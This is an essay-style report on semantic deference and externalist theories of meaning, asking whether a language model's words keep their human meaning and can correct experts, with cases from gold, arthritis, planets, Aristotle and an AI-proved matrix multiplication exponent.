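# Semantic deference when an AI system knows more than human experts

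## Meaning, experts and a model that knows more than they do

Semantic deference means using a word to refer to whatever other speakers, usually experts, refer to with it. A woman who says her ring is gold may be unable to tell gold from a good imitation, but her statement is still true if the ring is gold and false if it is brass. Cases like hers belong to metasemantics, the study of what makes a word or mental state mean what it does. Many philosophers who work on them are externalists, who think meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the substances around her or the habits of other speakers. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025).

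People who know less normally defer in this way to people who know more. Language models are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. A model learns the word "gold" from people, much as a layperson does, but in some subjects models now know things that no expert knows. When a model's output contradicts what the experts believe, their belief cannot simply serve as the standard of correctness, and it is not obvious what should replace it. This is a problem for anyone who trains a model to report what it knows, because training needs some standard of a correct answer.

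### Gold and arthritis

Hilary Putnam set out the idea behind semantic deference in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He argued against the traditional view that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines the word's extension, the set of things it is true of. Together, these claims imply that what is in a speaker's head determines what her words are true of. Putnam admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he used the word "elm", it was true of elms and not of beeches, so something outside his head had to make the difference.

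For gold, he asked the reader to think of the community as a factory. Some people have the job of wearing gold rings, some have the job of selling them, and a few have the job of telling whether a piece of metal really is gold. The wearer needs the word, because she cares whether the ring is gold or only looks like it. She does not need the test, since in case of doubt she can go to someone who has it. The community as a whole possesses the ways of recognising gold, and its members split up the work of knowing and applying them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Where it holds, he concluded, nothing that the average speaker learns fixes the word's extension; the state of the whole community does. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to work, and thought philosophers had pictured all words as hammers and screwdrivers. (He allowed that some words, "chair"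 for one, need no crew.)

In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) extended the point from words to thoughts with an argument in three steps. It begins with a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis: that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition he could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

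Burge then imagines a version of the story in which only the man's social surroundings differ. His body, sensations and history stay the same, down to every word he hears and speaks before he sees the doctor. But in this version doctors, lexicographers and informed laypeople apply "arthritis" to a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the last step, Burge argues that the man in the altered story does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh. His word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, neither does any other word he uses, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. So the man's beliefs differ between the two stories because the people around him differ, even though everything internal to him is the same.

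### Deferring about facts and deferring about meaning

The patient relies on his doctor in two ways that are easily confused. Epistemic deference is believing what experts say about a subject because they know more about it. It need not involve language. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, gives the example of someone who follows a silent hunter to find out which way to turn in a hunt for deer. Semantic deference concerns what a word means. In another of Thuns's examples, a passer-by remarks that the White House faces a subpoena. She may have only a vague idea of what a subpoena is, but listeners take her remark to be true or false according to what lawyers mean by the word.

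The targets can differ too. The patient accepts a diagnosis because this particular doctor gave it. Suppose the doctor turns out to be good at spotting the disease but badly confused about what it is. The patient would still have been talking all year about the ailment that medicine describes under that name, not the doctor's confused idea of it. Thuns argues that the patient was therefore deferring to the medical community for the meaning of his word.

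A speaker can defer to experts about what a word means while disagreeing with them about the facts. A junior doctor who thinks all her seniors are wrong about whether a patient has arthritis must mean the same thing by "arthritis" as they do in order to contradict them.

In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch point out that Putnam and Burge did not use the word "deference" in these papers. Cappelen and Deutsch also argue that speakers can share a word's reference through the causal connections between them, without deferring to anybody. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, reserve "semantic deference" for words whose meaning includes the deferring. Their example is an invented word, "gloobish", for whatever feature an AI system detects when its red light flashes. A person can start using the word immediately without learning anything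 about the feature. People might instead defer to the machine in a way that makes "gloobish" mean just the feature. The red light would then explain how the word got its meaning without being part of that meaning. Cappelen and Dever call this metasemantic deference. The gold and arthritis cases involve this kind of deference on the deferential reading, and this report calls it "semantic deference" from here on.

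### What a model takes from its teachers

A text-trained model is in roughly the same position with nearly every word it uses as Putnam was with "elm". It has never handled gold or had a sore wrist. It learned from a vast record of how people use words, through training that adjusted it whenever its prediction of the next word differed from what a person wrote. Burge's patient also learned "arthritis" from casual talk and reading, and moved towards common usage when corrected.

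Some of a model's teachers are wrong, but that alone does not invalidate the comparison. Thuns discusses a pupil, Alf, who learns the word "synecdoche" from a schoolteacher. A synecdoche names a whole by one of its parts, as in "all hands on deck". The teacher wrongly uses the word for metonymy, the broader practice of naming a thing by something connected with it. Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, a linguist denies it, and Alf accepts the correction. If Alf had meant what his teacher meant by the word, he and the linguist would have been talking about different things, and Alf would have had nothing to retract. It is more natural to say that Alf's word was answerable to the community of rhetoricians from the start, meaning that the community settled whether he applied it correctly. By the same reasoning, a model that learned "arthritis" partly from people who believe it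 can occur in the thigh could still mean arthritis by the word.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Alf plainly wants to speak the common language, but it is disputed whether a model wants or intends anything. Second, Cappelen and Dever discuss GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and treat it as optional to read its English-looking output by the conventions of English. They say that if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes a contestable argument about the sources of meaning to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

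The other reason is that a model is corrected differently from the patient. The doctor taught his patient the right use of a word, whereas next-word training pushes a model to match what the writer wrote, mistakes included. This training may produce either a direct reporter, which puts its own picture of the facts into our terms, or a human predictor, which answers as people would.

### Ways of knowing more

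A model may know more than the experts only because it has more data. Suppose a model has processed millions of medical records and forecasts who will develop arthritis better than any rheumatologist. The rheumatologists already have the concept of arthritis and lack only the records, so they would presumably agree with its forecasts if they had time to study those records.

A model can also be better than experts at inference. It may find a proof that a mathematician does not, even though both start from the same definitions and known theorems. The mathematician can still check the proof line by line.

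A model may also sort the world by categories that the experts lack. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that analyzes hospital records, weather patterns and traffic data to find out why lifespans in a community are falling, and attributes the decline to a cause that fits none of our existing categories. This is an example of what they call alien content. Semantic deference doesn't help here, because no expert has a word for the cause. When a model differs from the experts only in having more data or better inference, its corrections can still be stated in their vocabulary.

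### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Better inference has already produced a clear case of this. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes on the order of n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that by 2024 researchers had proved that ω is at most about 2.371, and that many expected the true value to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls hearing "extreme confidence" in 2 from colleagues over the decades. He was sceptical,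 though he had no strong argument for anything higher.

The exponent is 9/4. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it is no higher. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits this and other results to an internal frontier model. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method does better. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n² is a hundred million and n^(9/4) is a billion, so constant factors aside, the experts' favoured answer was too low by a factor of ten, and the gap widens as n grows. The November proof works by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether the items in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem permits.

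None of this changed what "ω" refers to. The researchers who expected 2 and the model that proved 9/4 were working with the same quantity under the same definition. If "the exponent" had meant "the number that complexity theorists believe the exponent to be", "ω is 9/4" would have been false when it appeared, or about something else. Aaronson took it to be true of ω, writing that "we now, finally, know the right answer". Like Burge's patient, the experts gave up a belief and kept the word, but unlike the patient, they had the definition right and were mistaken about the number.

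They did not have to accept the result on trust either. The November proof can be checked by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Outsiders have repeated the check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a rebuild of the formal proof, about 258,000 lines long, which passed two separate checking programs with no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. People have also reworked the argument for the October half. OpenAI's original proved that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs them, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm.

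Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the original question. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that 42% of the problems in the October release came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Whether they match is a question about meaning, and answering it takes a reader who understands both versions.

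Maier read through the file that states the theorem about ω and found it short. It describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly, and defines the exponent ω as the lower limit of the growth rates that such programs can achieve. Maier found one mismatch with the manuscript, which allows division while the file leaves it out. Strassen had shown in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite number systems.

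### Words without a proof checker

Few words have both a definition that everyone accepts and a procedure that can show that everyone has misapplied the word. In the arthritis example, a medical model might find a thigh inflammation with the same cause, course and cure as the disease in the joints, and report that the patient has arthritis in the thigh. Burge's patient said the same thing, and the doctor corrected him by saying that arthritis occurs only in joints. That correction is less convincing when the system knows more about the disease than the doctor does. The model may have misapplied the word, it may have discovered that the dictionary definition is too narrow, or its training may have given it the wider meaning from Burge's altered story. Everybody could agree about the state of the thigh and still not know which of these explanations was right.

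"Justice" is a harder case still. Thuns groups it with "science" and "democracy" as words whose meaning experts still dispute, though they take themselves to be arguing about the same thing. If nearly every jurist thought a practice just and a model called it unjust, critics could say that the model was wrong about the practice or that it was using the word in a different sense. There is no agreed definition or proof checker like Lean for testing the model's claim.

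Even in Putnam's account, expert belief is not the only standard for whether a word is used correctly. In 1750 nobody, expert or not, could have distinguished water from a liquid that merely behaved like it, but Putnam held that the word "water" already applied to H₂O and not to the imitation. If current expert belief does not settle whether a model's words are correct either, their correctness must depend on something besides that belief.

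## The view that the model's words keep the community's meaning

Social externalists, who emphasize how other speakers help fix a word's meaning, can treat a model like the junior doctor who contradicts her seniors. The people whose writing the model learned from determine which disease its word "arthritis" refers to. Whether a claim about that disease is true then depends on facts about the disease, regardless of who makes the claim. A model that reports a cause of arthritis no rheumatologist suspected may therefore be right while all of them are wrong.

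### Sharing concepts with a chatbot

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots could share human concepts in this way. His example is a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms by text and advises them on what to do. Butlin argues that it could have the concept of a rash or a headache, even though it has no skin and has never felt pain, because people constantly share concepts they only half understand. Someone with only a vague idea of what a virus is can still think about viruses, and can learn more about them from a virologist. What a concept refers to is distinct from the information a person attaches to it, so two people can attach very different information to a concept and still share it.

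Philosophers have proposed several ways that sharing a word could give people a shared concept, and Butlin argues that each would work for a chatbot. One is deference to experts, which he says a system shows if it is disposed to change how it applies a word when it learns that experts apply it differently. Suppose a chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and calls a patient's marker-pen drawing a tattoo. If it stops calling the drawing a tattoo when the patient corrects it, it has deferred.

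Laura and François Schroeter proposed a mechanism that needs no experts. Speakers who automatically treat each other's uses of a word as about the same thing form a tradition, and their concepts have the same reference because they belong to it. The chatbot would normally treat a patient's use of "shingles" as about the same thing as its own. Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan hold that a concept refers to whatever its owner uses it to track, and people often track things through what others say. Someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call may learn that a curlew is nearby only from a friend. The chatbot would likewise learn of a headache from the patient who reports it.

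People who only partly understand a word are usually like Burge's patient, who had felt arthritis but did not know the textbook definition. The chatbot knows the definition but has never felt anything. Some philosophers think it therefore cannot have concepts such as pain and red, which they believe a thinker can get only from experience. Butlin doubts this, pointing out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English.

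Butlin made this argument only for chatbots, because he thought that a bare language model has no function beyond continuing text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that two identical systems could then differ in whether their words refer, if the training that turns a language model into a chatbot left the model unchanged because it was already good enough. An externalist can accept this, since Burge's patient is also internally the same in both stories, though his word means something different in each. The result is odder for software, which people routinely copy, because whether a copy's words referred to anything would depend on which file it came from. Butlin has since modified his position, according to Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*.

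Butlin's test for deference suits a chatbot that knows less than the people it talks to. A system that deferred whenever experts applied a word differently could never correct them. Butlin allows that the chatbot might itself be an expert on technical medical concepts, in which case it is unclear whom it would defer to.

### The top of the chain

De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, discuss an example by the philosopher François Recanati in which a student, much like Alf, has learned the word "synecdoche" from a teacher. Recanati thought that the teacher's understanding gave the student's word its meaning. De Brabanter and Leclercq argue, as Thuns does about Alf, that the experts in rhetoric give it its meaning. They add that the teacher also defers to the best of those experts, even though she knows their definition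 rather well. The student relies on her only as a route to the experts, as people rely on dictionaries and parents.

The best experts have nobody to defer to, so something else must fix the meaning of their words. De Brabanter and Leclercq think that what fixes it varies from word to word. For some words it is an agreed expert definition, and they treat "arthritis" as one of these. For "game", which has no agreed definition, it is common usage. For "water", it is the nature of the substance itself. Speakers still defer to scientists about water, but only because scientists are best placed to find out what it is, and they defer to today's scientists only until better-informed ones replace them.

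What a model could correct depends on the kind of word. The United Nations, for example, defines "torture" as inflicting severe suffering to obtain information or to punish. A 2002 definition from the US Department of Justice required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. A model might discover that waterboarding causes more suffering than doctors had believed, which could change whether it counts as torture under either definition. But if a definition is all that gives the word its meaning, no discovery about pain could show which definition is right, and people would have to choose between them.

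A model trained on billions of sentences may describe how the community uses "game" more accurately than any lexicographer, and could show speakers that they are wrong about how they use the word. It could not show that nearly everyone misapplies the word, because the way nearly everyone uses it fixes its meaning. With "water", a model could surpass scientists and become the best available guide to what water is, but the word would still refer to the same stuff.

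People also disagree about what kind of word they are using. In one of De Brabanter and Leclercq's dialogues, a speaker insists that a tomato salad is a fruit salad because biologists classify tomatoes as fruit, and another replies that people don't use the word that way. A model's report of arthritis in a thigh could reflect the same sort of disagreement with doctors, about whether "arthritis" gets its meaning from a definition or from the nature of the disease. Doctors have probably never had to choose between these views, because the same people wrote the definition and researched the disease.

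### Producers and consumers of a name

Proper names have no definitions to argue about, which makes it simpler to see how far a model depends on people. Grindrod applies Gareth Evans's account from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). For Evans, each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community publicly associates with the thing named. Some of the information may be false. Producers can recognise the thing and add to the information through their own dealings with it. Consumers take in the information and use the name without any such contact. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". The practice would not exist without producers, but consumers still use the name in the fullest sense.

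Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. They have stored the information that goes with many names, and can rephrase it, expand on it and answer questions about it. He also cites promising early results from studies of whether models can sort names without special training. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for instance, a system should label Barbara a person, the UK a location and the NHS an organisation. But a model trained on text has never met Barbara or anyone else, so Grindrod concludes that models are only ever consumers, whose words get their meaning from people who have dealt with the things directly.

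A consumer can still know more than everyone else. Suppose a model compared every surviving ancient text and established that someone else wrote a work that scholars attribute to Aristotle. Neither the model nor the scholars ever met Aristotle, but they all use a name passed down from people who knew him, so the model would be correcting the scholars about the man they study.

A model that controls a telescope and follows a comet night after night can recognise the comet and gather new information about it, so by Evans's standard it is a producer. Grindrod's claim that models are always consumers holds for models that have only text, not for one with evidence of its own. At first this difference would not affect what the comet's name means, because the model would just be adding facts about the comet that astronomers had named.

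But over time, producers can move a name from one thing to another. Evans's best-known example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. Other people followed him, and it became the island's name, though nobody decided that it should. The same could happen with the comet. Suppose the telescope loses it, the model starts following a different one, and people get all their information from the model. The model's first reports after the switch would be false statements about the original comet. Years later, the same sentences might be true statements about the other one. Grindrod thinks that even a consumer with enough influence could affect a practice, as when an eminent historian spreads a falsehood about Aristotle. So if a community gets nearly everything it knows about a thing from one model,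 the model's errors could more easily change what the name refers to.

### Disputing what a sofa is

In *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge gave a reason to reject the idea that the leading expert's account of a thing fixes the meaning of its name. If that idea were true, a model that became the leading expert could never be wrong about what the thing is. Burge asked whether someone can deny what everyone takes to be the definition of a word and still be talking about the same thing.

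Burge's character knows that people take sofas to be furniture made for sitting on. Unlike the patient with arthritis, he isn't missing any information about the word. But he comes to suspect that the accepted account is wrong and that sofas are works of art or religious objects. He admits that people have sat on some sofas, but he thinks most would collapse under much weight and social expectations have distorted people's memories of sitting on them. He proposes reasonable ways to test his theory and is willing to be shown wrong.

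The theory is false, but Burge argues that it is a false theory about sofas. The man and his friends are arguing about the same objects, and they agree about what would settle the argument. When the sofas hold up, he will say that he was wrong about sofas, not that he had been using the word in a private sense. Burge then varies the surroundings, as he did with arthritis. In a community where the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects, and people use the word accordingly, a man with the same physical history would have true thoughts, but not about sofas.

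In Burge's account, people agree on clear examples of a thing before they agree on what it is. A definition is an attempt to say what the examples have in common. The most competent speakers defend their definitions by appealing to the examples, and all of them can be mistaken. The same applies to a model that human experts defer to. If a model rejects the accepted account of arthritis, it and the doctors can really disagree about arthritis, and either side may be wrong.

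Such a dispute probably has limits. The man with the theory about sofas still agrees with his friends about which objects are sofas and how to test his idea. Suppose he also denied that the thing in his living room was a sofa and that shops sell sofas, and refused every test. Some externalists would say that his word "sofa" still means what it does for everyone else because he learned it from them, and that his beliefs have become wildly irrational. Butlin notes that others think people stop sharing a concept once their understanding of it diverges far enough.

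Agreement about tests is the harder condition to meet when a model knows more than people do. The doubter's friends can settle the matter by sitting down, but a model might dispute an accepted definition using an analysis that no doctor can follow. The word could still refer to the same disease, but doctors would have trouble telling whether the model had discovered something or had begun to use the word differently.

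### The objection that models intend nothing

The discussion so far assumes that a model's words refer to things. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose account of names many externalists follow, held that a name keeps its reference as it passes from person to person only if each new user intends to refer to the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark lacks this intention. If deference requires such an intention, a system without intentions cannot defer.

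Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what language models write has no meaning. They reason that a word has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its user has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If she did, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

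They then extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give them one. Conventions determine which of these languages people use, but a speaker must still be following one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking. The intention need not be conscious. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

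Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. Software first breaks text into tokens, short strings of characters that often do not match words, and gives each one a number. The model learns to predict which token comes next. They argue that nothing in this process carries the information that the numbers stand for language, since the same kind of system can learn from brain scans or protein data. They add that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. On their view, then, nothing inside the model could be equivalent to Sita's thought about the animal. They say chatbots are useful because readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it an "ersatz meaning".

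The claim about "bat" is accurate only for the first stage of processing. Grindrod explains that older systems gave each word one fixed vector, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaces that vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. "Bat" therefore has a different internal representation after a passage about caves than after one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. By that definition, whether models have them is partly an experimental question, which facts about tokens do not settle.

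Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still appeal to their more general point that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But a description of the brain raises a similar difficulty. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea observes that an account of neurons firing does not mention intentions either, yet people have them.

### Inherited reference

An externalist can answer that a word's history, rather than anything inside its user, selects the right interpretation. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace them. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends them in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved the result, and the only thing Luke has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano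 is a sentence that wrongly credits him with it. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about Peano, and therefore false, even though Luke knows nothing that would let him tell Peano from Gödel.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because its history runs back through other speakers to Peano himself. A model trained on the sentence that Luke read receives a name with the same history, so its lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that its word refers. They also consider whether a speaker must draw some of the inferences that other speakers draw, such as the step from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". They see little difficulty here, since language models are best at learning connections between words.

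Mandelkern and Linzen think that any intention required for reference must be "lightweight", something like a tacit intention to belong to a linguistic community. They don't claim to prove that models have such intentions, or that models' words refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not determine which kind of bat Sita means. This is a fair objection about ambiguous words. Grindrod mentions one possible answer, Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, including how the conversation continues, can help settle what a word referred to.

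Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, goes further, arguing that a model's words can refer even if the model has no mental states. He thinks names keep their reference through training. According to Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Koch considers reading Kripke's condition as a ban on intending to use a name differently from the people one got it from. The aardvark's owner violates this ban, but a system with no intentions cannot.

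Green finds this too weak. If a woman used Barack Obama's name several times and then said she had not intended to refer to anyone, her listeners would doubt that she had referred to him, even though she had no contrary intention. Green would require an intention, possibly implicit, to use the name as others do. This brings back the question of whether models can intend anything, but he offers a way around it. If a person utters a Swahili sentence with some grasp of its grammar but no idea of its meaning, the sentence still means what it means in Swahili, and she may even say something true. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this kind of utterance a phatic act. Green argues that because models are sensitive to grammar, they perform phatic acts and their words carry their usual meanings. His argument covers words like "and" and "every" as well as names. It works less well for "bat", which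 has two usual meanings. Koch has defended the Kripkean account in a further reply.

Even if the argument from history succeeds, it may apply only to some words. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept it for names and for some words like "water". They think that words like "democracy" and "love" trace back to concepts in people's minds. "Here" and "us" need a speaker with a location and intentions. They describe models as highly atypical members of a linguistic community. Yet they also see a problem with denying that a model's words refer. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, readers could call its statements false only under an interpretation that they had supplied. By the same reasoning, a model whose words referred to nothing could not contradict an expert.

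Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects Koch's explanation but agrees that a model's words can refer. He argues that training uses human writing only as evidence about which words follow which, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. He bases this partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence because, by ChatGPT's own account, the description reproduced public documents and did not come from introspection.

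Wheeler traces the meaning of a system's output to the people who built it. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions, because its designers built it to do so. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel. If they shared an email account, an automatic message from their bank to "Samuel" would still refer to one of them, even if nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Wheeler argues that a language model's sentences can likewise be true or false because its designers meant it to answer questions with true sentences.

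This account fits a model that knows more than its users. When a thermostat's reading differs from the guess of everyone in the room, its display is still about the temperature, and it may well be correct. But the designers' intentions determine only what the display is supposed to show. If an engineer mistakenly wired the thermostat to show the average guess of the people in the room, the display would still be meant to show the temperature, but it would be correct only when the average guess was.

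## The view that words answer to the world or to later inquiry

Some externalists think deference plays no part in determining what words refer to, a position Cappelen and Deutsch call pure externalism. They think causal connections between speakers are enough to determine reference. If they are right, a model that knows more than every rheumatologist raises no new question about meaning.

### Reference without deference

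Cappelen and Deutsch find no claim about semantic deference in Putnam's discussion of gold. They take his remark that the wearer of a ring can rely on other speakers to mean only that she may need help finding out whether the ring is gold, which is epistemic deference. They also doubt that the community as a whole must be able to recognise whatever its words apply to, since people could talk about COVID before anyone could recognise every case of it.

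Burge stipulates that people in his altered story apply "arthritis" more widely. Those people include doctors, but Cappelen and Deutsch think the argument works just as well without experts. In their example, Max knows almost nothing about Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had been given the name "Alfred" and taken the same job, Max could have had exactly the same physical history but would have been thinking about a different man.

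Cappelen and Deutsch then ask which experts a patient is supposed to defer to. The person who knows most about arthritis may speak only Mandarin, and it would be strange if her beliefs determined what an English word means. A linguist may know everything about the word and be as confused about the disease as anyone else. Even a leading specialist who speaks English might have a small gap in her English and think that "arthritis" covers conditions outside the joints. Cappelen and Deutsch suspect that people really have in mind experts who use the word correctly. In that case the word must already have a correct use, so the experts cannot supply it.

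A model, too, could be the best diagnostician in the world and still have picked up an odd use of "arthritis" from its training data. Pure externalism therefore doesn't transfer authority over the word from human experts to the model, because knowing the most about the disease isn't enough to give anyone that authority.

Kripke argued that people can refer to Gödel even if most of what they believe about him is false. Cappelen and Deutsch extend this to beliefs about experts. Someone who rejects Western medicine may want to defer to the experts on arthritis but believe those experts are religious gurus. Someone else may regard all experts as part of a machinery of repression and refuse to defer to any of them. Both can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. People can also talk about subjects that have no experts, such as tallness. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's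 experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, people would still have been able to talk about quotation.

They reject on similar grounds Kripke's requirement that a speaker must intend to use a name as the person she heard it from does. Their example is an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself never to form that intention. His neighbour mentions a noisy new baby called Alpha. When the anarchist later grumbles that Alpha makes a ruckus at night, he is still talking about the neighbour's baby.

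This would partly answer the objection that models cannot refer because they intend nothing. But the anarchist has other intentions, such as to complain about a child. His case suggests that speakers can refer without one particular intention, but it does not show that a system with no intentions could refer to anything.

Cappelen and Deutsch also decline to say exactly which causal connections are enough. They borrow the philosopher Timothy Williamson's idea that causal relations unify the history of a word much as they unify the history of a tree or a society. They doubt that anyone can turn this idea into a strict definition. The lack of a definition matters little for human speakers, because nobody doubts that they belong to the practice, but it leaves open whether a model does. Training on text connects a model causally to earlier speakers, but not every causal connection is enough,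 since even a photocopier has one to the words it copies.

If training is the right sort of connection, a model's claims can contradict every rheumatologist and still be about the same disease. Whether people have reason to believe those claims is a separate question about evidence rather than meaning.

### A word that astronomers voted on

Pure externalism looks less natural for words that an authority has defined. IAU (2006) reports that the International Astronomical Union voted in August of that year to define "planet". Under the definition, a planet in the Solar System must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so in the union's usage it became a dwarf planet and was no longer a planet, although Pluto itself had not changed.

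Pure externalists can accept this. Cappelen and Deutsch allow that people can give words new meanings, as parents do when they name a child. The parents need not be experts, and people who later use the name need not defer to them. In the same way, astronomers could have given "planet" a new meaning by voting, and a model could have inherited that meaning from what people wrote afterwards.

A better-informed model could still correct astronomers about some things. It might show that one of the eight bodies on the IAU's list has not cleared its neighbourhood, in which case the list would be wrong by the IAU's own definition. It might also show that a different definition would be more useful, but that would be a reason for another vote, not evidence that astronomers had been misapplying their own term.

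The definition also had limited reach. Ekers (2006), in *IAU Planet Definition Committee*, wrote as the union's president that no law could enforce such decisions. Many planetary scientists never adopted the new definition. Some of them, writing in Astronomy (2018), prefer to call any round body that has never undergone nuclear fusion a planet, whatever it orbits, so many moons would count as planets. They counted at least 119 peer-reviewed papers, from before and after the vote, that implicitly use the word this way. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) reports a five-year study of the literature and concludes that the most useful classification follows geological complexity. It traces the idea that moons are not planets to a folk concept that astronomers accepted in the early twentieth century and later mistook for the Copernican one. Brusse, in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage*, argues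 that the word "planet" conceals two or more concepts, each with its own scientific use.

Many laypeople have not adopted the astronomers' definition of "planet" either. Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, estimated that 60% to 80% of the British and American users of a survey platform still thought of Pluto as a planet in December 2022. They gave some participants a short explanation of the new definition. An average of 13 hours later, they tested participants through a different account, hiding the question about Pluto among unrelated ones. Those who had read the explanation were less likely to treat Pluto as a planet, whether they were completing a sentence, listing features or sorting objects. A similar explanation that birds are dinosaurs changed only how people sorted objects.

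The experiment measured what people think, and externalists hold that this does not settle what their words refer to. Still, a model trained on writing by many different people learns several established uses of "planet", and it cannot give one correct answer about Pluto until the conversation shows which use is meant.

Landes and Reuter point out that astronomers redefined "planet", whereas "dinosaur" kept roughly its old meaning, the members of a certain branch of the evolutionary tree, and palaeontologists discovered that birds belong to that branch. A model that classified birds as dinosaurs before palaeontologists did would have been correcting them, but one that classified Pluto as something other than a planet in 1990 would at best have been predicting how astronomers would vote.

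### Samples that belong to several kinds

The dinosaur example assumes that people had already attached the word to a branch of the evolutionary tree and not, say, to large extinct reptiles. A purely causal theory has trouble explaining how, because a fossil belongs to both kinds. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because something must determine whether people named the thing as a member of one kind or another. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, gives the example of someone who introduces the word "mammal" while pointing at a cat. The cat is a mammal, but it is also feline, soft and orange, and the speaker is in causal contact with all of these properties.

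Max Deutsch, one of the two pure externalists, thinks that causation itself solves the problem. Hot acid breaks a glass beaker because it is hot, not because it is acidic. The glass would have survived cold acid, but it would still have broken if the hot liquid were not acidic. Deutsch then imagines Adam meeting a large, noisy animal in a forest and saying "I dub this an 'elephant'". Adam says this because the animal is an elephant, and he would have said it even if the animal had been quiet. So, according to Deutsch, the word refers to elephants and not to loud things.

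Papic replies that too many properties pass this test. The beaker would also have survived if the glass had been thicker or the shape different. This is not a problem in physics, where a breakage can have many causes, but Adam's word must refer to a single kind. Being a mammal also seems to pass, since an animal that was not a mammal could not have been an elephant. People separate the real cause from background conditions when they blame a house fire on a candle and not on the oxygen in the room, but which factor they count as the cause depends on their interests. Using that distinction here would bring back the human point of view that a purely causal account was supposed to avoid.

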